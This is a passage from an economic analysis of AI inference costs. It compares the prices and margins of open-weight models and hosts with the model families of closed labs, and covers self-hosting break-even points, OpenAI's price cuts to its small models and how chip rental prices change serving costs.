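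The reference task costs roughly $0.27 to $0.56 from a host that is fast and reliable enough to use, compared with $0.84 at Z.ai's list price. Competitive prices are a much better guide to the cost of running the model than the list price, but they only give that cost to within a factor of about two, and they assume that hosts sell somewhere near cost.

### Why a price can miss the cost

O'Claire (2026) noticed DeepSeek V4 listed at $0.09 next to an Anthropic model at $5.00. In *The Unbearable Cheapness of Open Weight Models*, he asks whether open-weight models are cheap because so many people have worked on running them efficiently or because their sellers are losing money on purpose.

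Sellers have several reasons to accept a loss:

- **Winning customers.** Z.ai's API brought in slightly less than it cost to run in the first half of 2025, and the company raised its prices once the models improved.
- **Spending investors' money.** Dina (2026), in *Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn for AI inference*, reports on one host's fundraising, and Fireworks raised about the same amount in July. Government grants or cheap public computing could also hold a price down, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.
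- **Collecting data.** In its *Interim Results Announcement*, Z.ai (2026) lists its developer customers as a source of long agent sessions for training. A developer that learns from its traffic can afford to sell it cheaply, while a host that trains no models gets much less from the data.
- **Filling idle chips.** A host that has already rented its servers gains from any sale that covers the extra electricity. OpenRouter lists batch use of GLM-5.2 at $0.322 for input and $0.989 for output, about half of host A's prices. That could be below the host's average cost and still be worth accepting.

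Prices for GLM-5.2 are partial evidence that Z.ai isn't selling the model at a loss to promote its brand. Several independent hosts charge less than half of Z.ai's output price, and they gain nothing from Z.ai's reputation, so they don't have that reason to sell at a loss. Investors could be covering losses at those hosts too, but the hosts' reported margins, described below, make that unlikely for the market as a whole.

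Prices can also stay above cost, most obviously for very large models, because fewer companies can host them well. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, but a server with eight B300 chips has only about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory. A host has to connect several servers or compress the model further.

Licences can keep rivals out of the market altogether. According to daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, a summary of a blog post, Kimi and Mistral have added restrictive conditions to their licences, Meta has stopped releasing the weights of its newest models, and Alibaba increasingly offers models only through its own API. The post compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which hold down the price of the branded product only while someone is allowed to make them.

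Chips are scarce as well. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that hosts that lease computing capacity are finding it harder to get enough, and that some have started buying hardware. When every host is at capacity, none gains by cutting its price.

Competition also weakens once customers have fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on their own data. Vickery and Sarracino report that 95% of the tokens Fireworks processes come from models that customers have fine-tuned. Fireworks doesn't let customers export the resulting weights, so they can't move these models to a cheaper host.

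Some buyers will also pay more for a provider they trust. In November 2026, Together AI notified customers that some of the prompts they had sent in June and July had leaked (*Security event*, 2026).

### What the accounts show

Two Chinese developers of open-weight models, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now publish accounts. The hosts are private companies, so the figures for them are analysts' estimates.

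| Seller | Sales covered | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | API and other cloud services | −0.4% |
| Z.ai, all of 2025 | API and other cloud services | 18.9% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2026 | API and other cloud services | 24.6% |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | Whole company | 17.9% |
| Fireworks, 2026 | Whole company | about 50% |
| Together AI, 2026 | Whole company | about 45% |

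These margins are all far below the 70% to 90% that OpenAI and Anthropic probably earn on API tokens. DeepSeek's 84.5% margin from 2025 was theoretical and assumed that every customer paid full price.

Z.ai's overall margin has been falling while its API margin has been rising. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) gives an overall margin of 56.3% for 2024 and 41.0% for 2025, and it fell to 26.4% in the first half of 2026. The company used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines, which is more profitable. API and cloud sales grew from 15% to 87% of revenue in a year, so the overall margin is now close to the API margin.

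MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) is less useful for this comparison, because 37% of its $116.6 million revenue came from consumer products such as a video generator, and it gives no separate margin for the rest. MiniMax's margin on its API and business customers would be 28% if the consumer products broke even, and 5% if they had a 40% margin.

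Z.ai's gross profit covered about an eighth of its research spending in the half-year, and MiniMax's covered about 7%. Investors are paying for the training of these models, which is one reason hosts can get them for free. Both companies still charged more for tokens than it cost to serve them.

Sacra's *Fireworks AI* puts Fireworks's gross margin at about 50%, with a target of 60%. Fireworks rents its chips, so its costs already include the chip owners' profits. The 50% also covers fine-tuned models and reserved servers, which Sacra expects to be more profitable than selling popular models by the token. Sacra's *Together AI* estimates a margin of about 45%, but only 30% to 40% of Together's revenue comes from per-token sales, and most of the rest comes from renting out chips. Either host's margin on an ordinary model like GLM-5.2 could be well below its average.

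Fireworks' traffic provides a rough check on its numbers. Vickery and Sarracino cite its claim to process 25 trillion tokens a day, and its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in July, which implies revenue of about $0.11 per million tokens. At a 50% margin, the cost would be about $0.055 per million tokens, or $0.11 for the reference task's 2.02 million tokens. However, many of the tokens Fireworks processes probably come from models smaller than GLM-5.2.

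### Reconciling the margins with the hardware

Serving the reference task with GLM-5.2 costs about $0.05 to $0.06 at full load, according to the hardware estimates. Host A charges $0.56 for the same task, which seems to imply a margin of around 90%, nearly twice what Sacra reports for Fireworks.

Most of that difference arises because the hardware estimates assume that a giant cloud company owns the chips and keeps them fully busy. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.2 — B200 vs H200 Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a B200 chip at $1.73 an hour for such an owner. If a host instead rented the chip for $4 an hour and used half its capacity (both figures are invented), its cost would be 4.6 times as high, or $0.23 to $0.28 for the reference task. Host A's margin would then be 50% to 59%, and the flex tier would roughly break even, which would be plausible if the tier is meant to fill idle hours.

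Z.ai's 24.6% margin is harder to reconcile with host A's price. If that margin applied to GLM-5.2 at list price, the reference task would cost Z.ai $0.63 to serve, more than host A charges for it. If Z.ai's costs are no higher than host A's price, its margin on the model at list price is at least 33%. If host A keeps half of its price as margin and Z.ai has the same costs, Z.ai's margin is about two thirds.

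The 24.6% is probably lower because it covers several older models and apparently also subscriptions with generous limits. Z.ai says its average API price roughly doubled after the start of 2026 and its cost per token fell by 80%, which together would have raised its 2025 margin of 18.9% to about 92%. The half-year figure is far lower, so either most of the improvement came late or the 80% applies to only part of the traffic. A rising share of cached tokens would also lower the average cost per token without making any task cheaper to serve.

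It is reasonable to assume that 25% to 50% of a host's price is margin. The margin assumed for Z.ai's list price should be higher than the one in its accounts. Taking 25% to 50% off host A's price gives a cost of $0.28 to $0.42 for the reference task.

### Running the model yourself

Whether a company saves money by running the model on a rented server depends on how busy it keeps the machine.

SemiAnalysis' November figure for the cost of running GLM-5.3 on B200 chips was about $0.03 per million tokens, counting cached input. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2, so the figure should apply to both models. At $1.73 per chip-hour, that figure implies about 58 million tokens per chip-hour, or 460 million per hour for an eight-chip server. At the assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, the server costs $32 an hour, or $23,360 a month.

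| Utilisation | Reference tasks per month | Cost per million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17,000 | $0.70 | $1.41 |
| 30% | 50,000 | $0.23 | $0.47 |
| 70% | 116,000 | $0.10 | $0.20 |

At 10% utilisation, the open-weight model costs nearly as much per task as Claude Opus 5.5 does at list price. At 70%, it costs about a third of what host A charges.

The rent is the same however many tasks the server handles, so the break-even volume is simple to calculate:

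break-even tasks per month = monthly cost of the server / host's price per task

| Alternative | Price per task | Break-even tasks per month | Utilisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai at list price | $0.84 | 28,000 | 17% |
| Host A | $0.56 | 42,000 | 25% |
| Flex tier | $0.27 | 87,000 | 52% |

A 40-hour working week is 24% of the hours in a week. A company whose staff use agents only during office hours would fall just short of breaking even against host A, even if the server were full throughout those hours. To break even, it would also need overnight work, such as testing or processing documents in bulk.

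The table leaves out labour. Adding $10,000 a month for part of an engineer's time raises the break-even against host A from 42,000 tasks to 60,000. The throughput is also what specialists achieve after careful tuning. At half that throughput, the break-even number of tasks would stay the same, but the server would have to be busy for twice as long to handle them.

Buying is cheaper than renting for a company that can keep the machines busy for years. If it could match a giant cloud company's $1.73 per chip-hour, the server would cost about $10,100 a month and break even against host A at 18,000 tasks. Few buyers can get that price, and hardware bought today will have to compete with newer hardware. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.2 — B300 vs H200 Performance per Dollar* uses an hourly cost of $1.41 for the older H200, from SemiAnalysis' August 2025 survey. By July 2026, SemiAnalysis' figure had fallen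 to $1.22, but a company that bought at the earlier price would still have the higher cost.

### Will competition bring down the closed labs' margins?

Alderson (July 2026) argued in *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)* that open-weight models were about to force prices down across the industry. He considered GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model to compete properly with Opus and GPT in agent work. In Claude Code he could hardly tell it from Opus, except that it was slow, could not read images and lacked good web search. Its output cost about $4.40 per million tokens, under 20% of Opus's price and about 15% of GPT-5.5's. He guessed that the closed labs' margin on computing was around 90%, which would leave rivals plenty of room to charge less.

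He also pointed out that switching is easy. Z.ai and Fireworks accept requests in the same format as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a developer only has to change a web address and a key to use GLM-5.2 inside the closed labs' own coding tools.

GLM-5.2 writes more tokens than Opus to do the same job, so Alderson expected buyers to save less than the full difference in token prices. He guessed that it would still be more than 50% cheaper for nearly all work. Arize's measurements from the same month support him on cost per attempt, where GLM-5.2 cost 51% less than GPT-5.5. But GLM-5.2 failed more often, so it was only 21% cheaper per success.

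In *Winners and losers in the coming AI margin collapse (part 2)*, Alderson bets that the margin on running models will fall towards zero, with the gains going to chip suppliers and users. He is less sure that the frontier labs will lose. They could stay far enough ahead that customers keep paying extra, or offer their best models only inside their own agent products, where customers can't swap in a cheaper one.

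The closed labs have since responded with lower prices. Opus output cost $25 per million tokens when Alderson wrote, and Opus 5.5 costs $20. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a September conference credited both open-weight models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with helping businesses control their spending. On the reference task, July's Opus would have cost $2.40, or 2.9 times as much as GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's prices. Opus 5.5 costs 1.9 times as much as GLM-5.2.

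But hosts have cut their prices too. In July, Alderson gave $4.40 as the going rate for GLM-5.2 and expected it to fall. By November, host A charged less than half that. Opus 5.5 costs 2.8 times as much as host A on the reference task, so a buyer who shops around still gets about the same discount as in July.

The price cuts would also follow from Alderson's argument, so they are evidence against it only if the labs' costs fell just as fast. The effect on Anthropic has been small so far. Price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by 3% to 4%, while its sales grew by almost half.

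Customers may not care much about price yet. Vickery and Sarracino found no relationship between a model's popularity on OpenRouter and how much intelligence it offered for the money. A model's rank on intelligence, regardless of price, did predict its use. They warn that OpenRouter handles only 5% to 10% of the world's tokens and attracts many start-ups, and they see signs that large companies are becoming more careful about spending. Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding by April and then capped each engineer at $1,500 a month per tool.

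The margins on open-weight models aren't consistent with a fall to zero either. Z.ai's API margin rose by 25 percentage points in a year, and the company raised its prices while usage grew. Sacra's margin estimates for Fireworks and Together AI are still close to 50%, even though more than 20 companies sell the same model. A chip shortage may explain these margins, in which case Alderson could still be right once supply catches up.

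## Cheap models within a frontier lab's family

Most of the comparisons so far have used Claude Opus 5.5 as the closed model, but labs that sell a strong model also sell weaker, cheaper ones, and open-weight models compete much more directly with those. Since June 2026, the prices of the closed labs' most and least expensive models have also moved very differently, and the margins have probably moved with them.

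### How the labs build and price a family

OpenAI's four model sizes, from smallest to largest, are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra. Anthropic's are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Google calls its cheaper Gemini models Flash.

The labs intend the model sizes for different work. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes Luna as suited to high-volume jobs such as summarising documents and extracting data, Sol to writing and reviewing code, and Astra to the hardest problems. Customers can also combine them. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) suggests having Sol plan a change to a program and Luna write the code and run the tests.

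These are list prices per million tokens in autumn 2026 and the cost of the reference task, which uses 2 million input tokens (90% of them cache reads) and 20,000 output tokens. The OpenAI prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and its help pages, and the Anthropic prices come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

| Model | Input | Output | Cache reads | Reference task |
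|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 | $3.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | $0.05 | $0.39 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.048 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 | $3.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $1.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $0.96 |

The last column leaves out cache-write fees. It also assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which makes the small ones look cheaper than they are if they take more steps to finish a job.

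OpenAI seems to set prices by where a model sits in its family. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra for input, output and cache reads, Terra costs half as much as Sol, and Luna's input and output cost a tenth of Terra's. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 family in June, Terra cost exactly half as much as Sol and Luna exactly a fifth. Serving costs don't fall in round fractions, so the price of one size is weak evidence about the cost of another.

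Small models are cheaper to run mainly because the chips have fewer parameters to read and less arithmetic to do. Making a small model good is harder. One method is distillation, in which a lab runs its large model on a huge number of prompts and trains the small model to reproduce the answers. The lab can also train the small model to match the probabilities the large model gives to each possible next token, which carry more information than the answer alone. The lab has already paid to train the large model, which is the expensive part.

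It is unclear how much the labs rely on distillation. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) suggests that they distill their flagships, because the cheap models come out so soon afterward. Claude Haiku 5.5 came out two weeks after Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out 19 days after GPT-6 Astra. But training several sizes in parallel on the same data would produce the same timing. OpenAI said that it trained GPT-6 Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), and this is consistent with either explanation.

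### Where open-weight models compete

A buyer who needs the strongest model available has two or three sellers to choose from, all of them closed labs. A buyer who needs to sort a million support emails has dozens of choices, and many of them are open-weight models that any host can sell. Franzen compares list prices at the time of GPT-6 Luna's release in September 2026:

| Model | Weights | Input | Output |
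|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Open | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Open | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | Open | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | Closed | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 |

For new text, Luna is cheaper than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at any time of day. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Sol和Luna，API价格降至低价区间挑战DeepSeek* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, notes that DeepSeek charges less for cache reads, at 0.02 yuan per million tokens off-peak. That is about $0.003, compared with $0.01 for Luna. An agent's input is mostly cache reads, so the two models cost almost the same off-peak. The reference task costs $0.048 on Luna and $0.047 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash off-peak, or roughly $0.09 on DeepSeek at peak.

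虎嗅网 rates DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as clearly more capable overall than GPT-6 Luna. Franzen reports that Luna improved on its predecessor's benchmark results, but Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reports that it was weaker than its predecessor in the only independent measurement on launch day. If it is weaker, part of the price cut may reflect a smaller model.

Closed labs have cut prices most where they have the most rivals. This is how the cost of the reference task changed for each size over the second half of 2026:

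| Size | Earlier price | Autumn price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $0.50 (GPT-5.6, June) | $0.048 | 90% |
| OpenAI Terra | $1.25 (GPT-5.6, June) | $0.39 | 69% |
| OpenAI Sol | $2.50 (GPT-5.6, June) | $0.78 | 69% |
| OpenAI Astra | $4.80 (GPT-6, September) | $3.12 | 35% |
| Claude Opus | $2.40 (Opus 5, July) | $1.56 | 35% |
| Claude Fable | $4.80 (Fable 5, June) | $3.45 | 28% |

Only Fable's cache-read price fell, from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. Cache reads were 38% of Fable 5's bill on the reference task, so the saving there is 28%. Woolf estimates that the cut makes Fable 70–75% cheaper to use for coding. That would be right if cache reads were 96–99% of the bill, but those figures are closer to their share of the tokens.

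By September, Astra had replaced Sol, OpenAI's strongest model in June. For a customer who always buys OpenAI's best model, the cost of the reference task therefore rose from $2.50 to $3.12, while the cost on the cheapest model fell from $0.50 to less than $0.05. The most expensive model in the family now costs 65 times as much as the cheapest, up from 5 times.

Competition explains this pattern well, since open-weight rivals are strongest at the low end of the market. But a lab could also have found bigger savings on small models than on large ones, and price alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

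### The 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna

One of these price changes is unusually informative because the model stayed the same. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, and Willison (2026) gives Luna's launch prices as $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On 30 July, OpenAI cut them to $0.20 and $1.20. It also cut cache reads from $0.10 to $0.02, so the cut was 80% whatever mix of tokens a customer used. It cut Terra's price by 20% and left Sol's unchanged. Amazon, which also sells OpenAI's models, made the same cuts the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026).

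Luna's new price is 20% of its old price. If the new price covers the cost of serving Luna, and that cost didn't change, then at least 80% of the old price was margin.

Both conditions could fail. A more general version allows for a fall in serving cost and for some margin on the new price:

old margin = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − new margin) / (1 − fall in serving cost)

| Fall in serving cost | Old margin if the new price just breaks even | Old margin if the new margin is 20% | Old margin if the new margin is 50% |
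|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 84% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% | 80% | 88% |
| 30% | 71% | 77% | 86% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 50% |

The old margin on Luna could only have been small if OpenAI has since cut the cost of serving it by well over half or now sells it at a loss.

OpenAI attributes the cut to cheaper serving. It described the engineering the day before the cut in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on the chips, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%. Sol also improved the small draft model used in speculative decoding, which made generating tokens over 15% more efficient. If both gains applied in full to Luna, its serving cost would have fallen by about 30%.

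OpenAI also says that better load balancing, which decides which chips handle which requests, "dramatically reduced" its costs, but it gives no number. To account for the whole price cut, load balancing and everything else would have had to reduce the remaining cost by another 71%.

The same post describes ways to finish a job with fewer tokens, such as training the model to take a more direct route and keeping irrelevant text out of the agent's history. These lower a customer's bill but can't explain a lower price *per token*.

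The efficiency explanation has a more basic problem. Sol tuned its own draft model and helped optimise the software that serves OpenAI's models, so Sol should also have become cheaper to run. OpenAI did not change Sol's price on 30 July. It started selling a faster version of Sol at twice the price, and three weeks later it cut Sol's standard price for a limited period, by 20% for input and a third for output. A gain shared by the whole family would not by itself produce cuts of 80%, 20% and zero on the same day. OpenAI could have made separate improvements to Luna, but its announcements don't describe any on that scale.

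The timing also counts against it. Axios's *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cut came only three weeks after launch, whereas such cuts often take months. Some of the engineering gains may have been in place at launch, in which case the June price already reflected them.

The other possibility is that OpenAI now sells Luna below cost to win customers. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) cites analysts who thought that price cuts could increase usage but strain the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of their planned share sales. OpenAI hasn't published Luna's size, but the hardware estimates for open-weight models give an idea of whether a loss is likely:

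| If Luna costs as much to run as | Cost of the reference task | Margin at $0.50 (June) | Margin at $0.10 (July) | Margin at $0.048 (GPT-6 Luna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, full load | $0.008–0.03 | 94–98% | 70–92% | 37–83% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 50% utilisation | $0.016–0.06 | 88–97% | 40–84% | −25% to 67% |
| GLM-5.2, full load | $0.05–0.06 | 88–90% | 40–50% | −25% to −4% |
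| GLM-5.2, 50% utilisation | $0.10–0.12 | 76–80% | −20% to 0% | −150% to −108% |

Luna's June price would have given a margin of at least 76% in every row. Its July price is profitable in most cases. GPT-6 Luna's price is profitable only if the model is about as cheap to run as DeepSeek's small model, which is plausible since OpenAI sells it for high-volume work.

OpenAI's behaviour since July also makes a deliberate loss less likely. It halved Luna's price again in September with GPT-6 Luna, and a spokesperson told Franzen that the new price was permanent. Google's discount for Gemini 3.8 Flash is temporary, and the model's price will double in January 2027. OpenAI also says it works in a "compute-constrained world". A company short of chips has little reason to use them for unprofitable work when they could serve Sol, although it might accept a very low price for capacity that would otherwise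 sit idle.

Competition fits the evidence better than either of these explanations. Reuters attributes the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is a questionable example, because Luna already cost less per task before the cut ($0.21 against $0.37) at the same score on Artificial Analysis' index. But customers who compared list prices would have seen GLM-5.2 as cheaper, at $4.40 per million output tokens against Luna's $6.

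DeepSeek was probably the bigger threat. When OpenAI announced the cut, it published a chart of Artificial Analysis' scores against cost per task. *OpenAI突然宣布* (江, 2026) reads the chart as showing Luna just over 50 at about $0.05 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 44 and costing less than most frontier models. Woolf notes that Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on this chart. The chart was OpenAI's advertisement, but the scores came from an outside company, and the $0.05 is close to the $0.042 that the cut implies (a fifth of $0.21).

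Like Alderson, Woolf thinks easy switching has made models something like a commodity. He sees a tit-for-tat between OpenAI and Anthropic, but suspects that ordinary rivalry between them doesn't fully explain a price cut as large as 80%. Competition from open-weight models at the bottom of the market could be another cause.

Luna's June price was therefore probably around 70% to 90% margin, and OpenAI gave up much of that margin in July. Cheaper serving may also have cut the old cost by up to about 30%, or more if the load-balancing gains were large. Luna may still have a margin, but it is much smaller than in June.

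Flagship prices may have had more to do with lower running costs. According to Woolf, Anthropic said it priced Opus 5.5 lower than Opus 5 because the new model needs less computing to run. If so, Anthropic's margin on Opus may not have changed.

### Why one company-wide margin misleads

If margins differ this much between sizes, a lab's average margin can be wrong for every model it sells. The average weights each model by its revenue:

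average margin = (cheap models' share of revenue × their margin) + (everything else's share × its margin)

Suppose a lab's average margin is 70%, the rough estimate for OpenAI's and Anthropic's paying customers, and its cheap models bring in a fifth of revenue at a 20% margin. On $100 of revenue, the lab keeps $70. The cheap models contribute $4 of that from $20 of sales, so the lab's other models contribute $66 from $80 of sales, a margin of 82.5%.

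The result depends on two numbers that the labs don't publish. Here is the margin on everything else, with the average held at 70%:

| Margin on cheap models | 5% of revenue | 10% of revenue | 20% of revenue | 30% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| 20% | 73% | 76% | 82.5% | 91% |
| 50% | 71% | 72% | 75% | 79% |

Luna is so cheap that it probably brings in less than a fifth of revenue. If a lab sold only GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and every job was the reference task, Luna would have to handle 80% of the jobs to bring in a fifth of the money. If its share of revenue were 5% to 10%, the flagship's margin would be only a few points above the average. The average margin is therefore a fairly good guide to the models that bring in most of the revenue, but a bad one for the cheap models.

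Here is how much difference it makes to the estimated serving cost of the reference task:

| Model | List price | Cost at the 70% average | Cost at its own margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.56 | $0.47 | $0.27 (at 82.5%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.048 | $0.014 | $0.038 (at 20%) |

Using the average would overstate the flagship's cost by about 70% and put Luna's at little more than a third of the right figure. The example's margins are invented and applied to models from two different labs, so the error sizes are only illustrative.

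Removing margins therefore matters a lot for flagships and much less for cheap models. At list price, Opus 5.5 costs 2.8 times as much as GLM-5.2 from host A, the reliable mid-priced host on OpenRouter. If host A's margin is 30%, its cost is $0.39, and Opus 5.5 at an 82.5% margin costs 0.7 times as much to run as GLM-5.2, a fourfold change in the ratio. Luna costs about the same as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at list price. If DeepSeek's margin is also 30%, Luna costs 1.2 times as much to run at a 20% margin, or 0.7 times at 50%.

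### Who sells the best model at each budget

The cheap end of the market has moved towards the closed labs in the past few months. The best evidence comes from Village, a software company, which asked which model a buyer should choose at each of 201 per-task budgets.

Village scored each model's capability from public benchmark results, separately for each reasoning setting. It then estimated the cost per task from what evaluators had paid to run the models through hosted APIs. It set budgets from 1% to 300% of the cost of running GPT-5 at high effort, each about 3% higher than the last. For each budget, it picked the highest-scoring model that cost no more and recorded whether that model was open or closed.

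At the end of June, an open-weight model was the best buy at 41% of budgets, and DeepSeek V4 Flash alone was the best buy at nearly a third. By 31 October, the open-weight share had fallen to 3%. Village credits most of the change to GPT-6 Luna in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, along with Claude Haiku 5.5. Nearly all the budgets where an open model is still the best buy are at the low end, where Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash lead.

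The share has moved around a lot since 2024:

| Year | End of March | End of June | End of September | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6% | 42% | 19% | 32% (December) |
| 2025 | 7% | 7% | 52% | 30% (December) |
| 2026 | 26% | 41% | 20% | 3% (31 October) |

The open share averages about 26% over the 11 quarter-ends. June was well above that and October well below, so comparing only those two dates may exaggerate how lasting the change is. The high points tend to come from single releases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took nearly half of all budgets in the week it came out in September 2025, and the open share then fell to 30% by December as closed labs released cheaper models. One strong release from DeepSeek could push the share back up, although 3% is the lowest figure in the series.

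Village checked whether the result depended on its choices of models and budgets. The pattern held when it counted only models with scores on at least 10 families of benchmarks, and when it narrowed the budgets to between 3% and 100% of GPT-5's cost. Widening the budgets to between 0.3% and 1,000% raised open models' October share to 16%, because tiny open-weight models win at the lowest budgets. These figures imply that open models hold roughly nine in ten of the budgets between 0.3% and 1% of GPT-5's cost.

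The method exaggerates the swings. Each budget has one winner, so an open model that scores slightly below a closed one at the same cost gets no credit, even though benchmark scores aren't precise enough to settle close cases. Open models held 5 of the 21 places on Village's frontier in October, compared with 8 of 19 in June. This decline is much smaller than the drop from 41% to 3% because the remaining open models each cover a narrow range of budgets or fall below the cheapest budget.

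Little independent data is available to check this against. OpenAI's July chart, which uses Artificial Analysis' results, also shows Luna offering more capability for the money than GLM-5.2 after the price cut. Arize's test from the same month didn't include Luna, and neither source covers the September and October releases that produced the 3%. Before those releases, though, usage was shifting toward open-weight models, whose share of traffic on Vercel's gateway rose to 56% in August. A buyer can reasonably choose an open model for reasons that Village's scores don't measure, such as control over data or the option of fine-tuning.

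Village offers three explanations for the closed labs' lead. They can distil their own flagships, while their terms of service generally bar competitors from training on the outputs. They release whole families of models at once, so OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models alone hold 11 of the 21 places on the frontier. They may also serve tokens more cheaply because they operate at enormous scale, in Google's case on its own chips.

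All three could be true without the labs having accepted lower margins, but the Luna cut suggests that they did. Village's costs are API prices, so they include the seller's margin. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, Luna became a much better buy with no change in its capability, its training or the rest of its family. Some of the closed labs' gains at the bottom of the market could therefore come from lower prices rather than lower running costs.

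Scale also gives the frontier labs less of a cost advantage than it seems to. Most developers of open-weight models serve far less traffic than OpenAI, but customers can buy the same models from large hosts such as Fireworks, which have enough simultaneous users on a popular model to get most of the saving from batching. The remaining advantages of scale are cheaper chips, steadier demand and more engineers to tune the software. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* argues that infrastructure can protect the frontier labs from open-weight competition as long as they keep optimising it. That is possible, but it would show up as a lower serving cost, which the labs' price lists don't show.

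## How the supply of computing power changes the cost

Every estimate of serving cost needs an hourly chip price, which can vary several-fold for the same chip. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning an NVIDIA B200 costs a very large cloud company $1.73 an hour. On 28 November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent for a B200 at $9.52 an hour. Both figures can be right because the first is the owner's cost and the second is what a customer pays when chips are scarce.

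### Three prices for one chip-hour

The accounting cost spreads what the owner paid over the chip's working life:

accounting cost per hour = purchase price / hours of working life + hourly cost of electricity, buildings and staff

If a chip and its share of the server cost $43,800 and last five years (43,800 hours), the purchase costs $1.00 an hour before interest. An owner who borrows at 5% pays about $1.15 an hour, and one who borrows at 15% pays $1.49. The higher rate is realistic for some companies. Patience, an industry analyst, says that unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yield around 15%.

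The rental rate is what a customer pays to use a chip today. Over many years it has to cover the owners' costs, but in any given month it depends mostly on how many customers want chips and how many are free.

The opportunity cost is what the owner gives up by using the chip for one job and not another:

opportunity cost of a task = chip-hours the task uses × the most those chip-hours could have earned elsewhere

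If someone is waiting to rent the chip at $9.52 an hour, an hour of the owner's own use costs at least that much, however little the owner paid for the chip. If nobody wants to rent it, an extra hour of use costs only the electricity. Assuming a B200 draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $0.12 an hour.

The reference task takes about 126 seconds of B200 time on GLM-5.2, going by SemiAnalysis' November measurements at full load. This is what it costs at each hourly price:

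| Price of a chip-hour | Who would use it | Cost of the task on GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.12 | An owner with idle chips | $0.004 |
| $1.73 | A very large cloud company's accountants | $0.06 |
| $4.00 | A host with a cheap long-term lease (assumed) | $0.14 |
| $9.52 | Someone renting in late November | $0.33 |

The model, the chip and the software are the same in every row, yet the highest cost is about 80 times the lowest.

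Host A, the reliable mid-priced seller of GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter, charges $0.56 for the task. At that price, a B200 earns about $16 an hour when fully busy and $8 when half busy. The owner of a half-busy chip would earn more by renting it out at $9.52 an hour than by selling tokens. Hosts keep selling at these prices, so most of them are probably using chips they bought or leased earlier for much less. EconoTimes calls the $9.52 an implied price, so large customers may also pay less.

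The rent matters even more to a company that wants to run the model itself. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, an eight-chip server has to be busy 25% of the time to match host A's price, and at $9.52 it has to be busy 60% of the time. At the higher rent, it can't match the $0.27 flex tier at all, because the task costs $0.33 even at full load.

### A flagship task and a cheap one on the same chips

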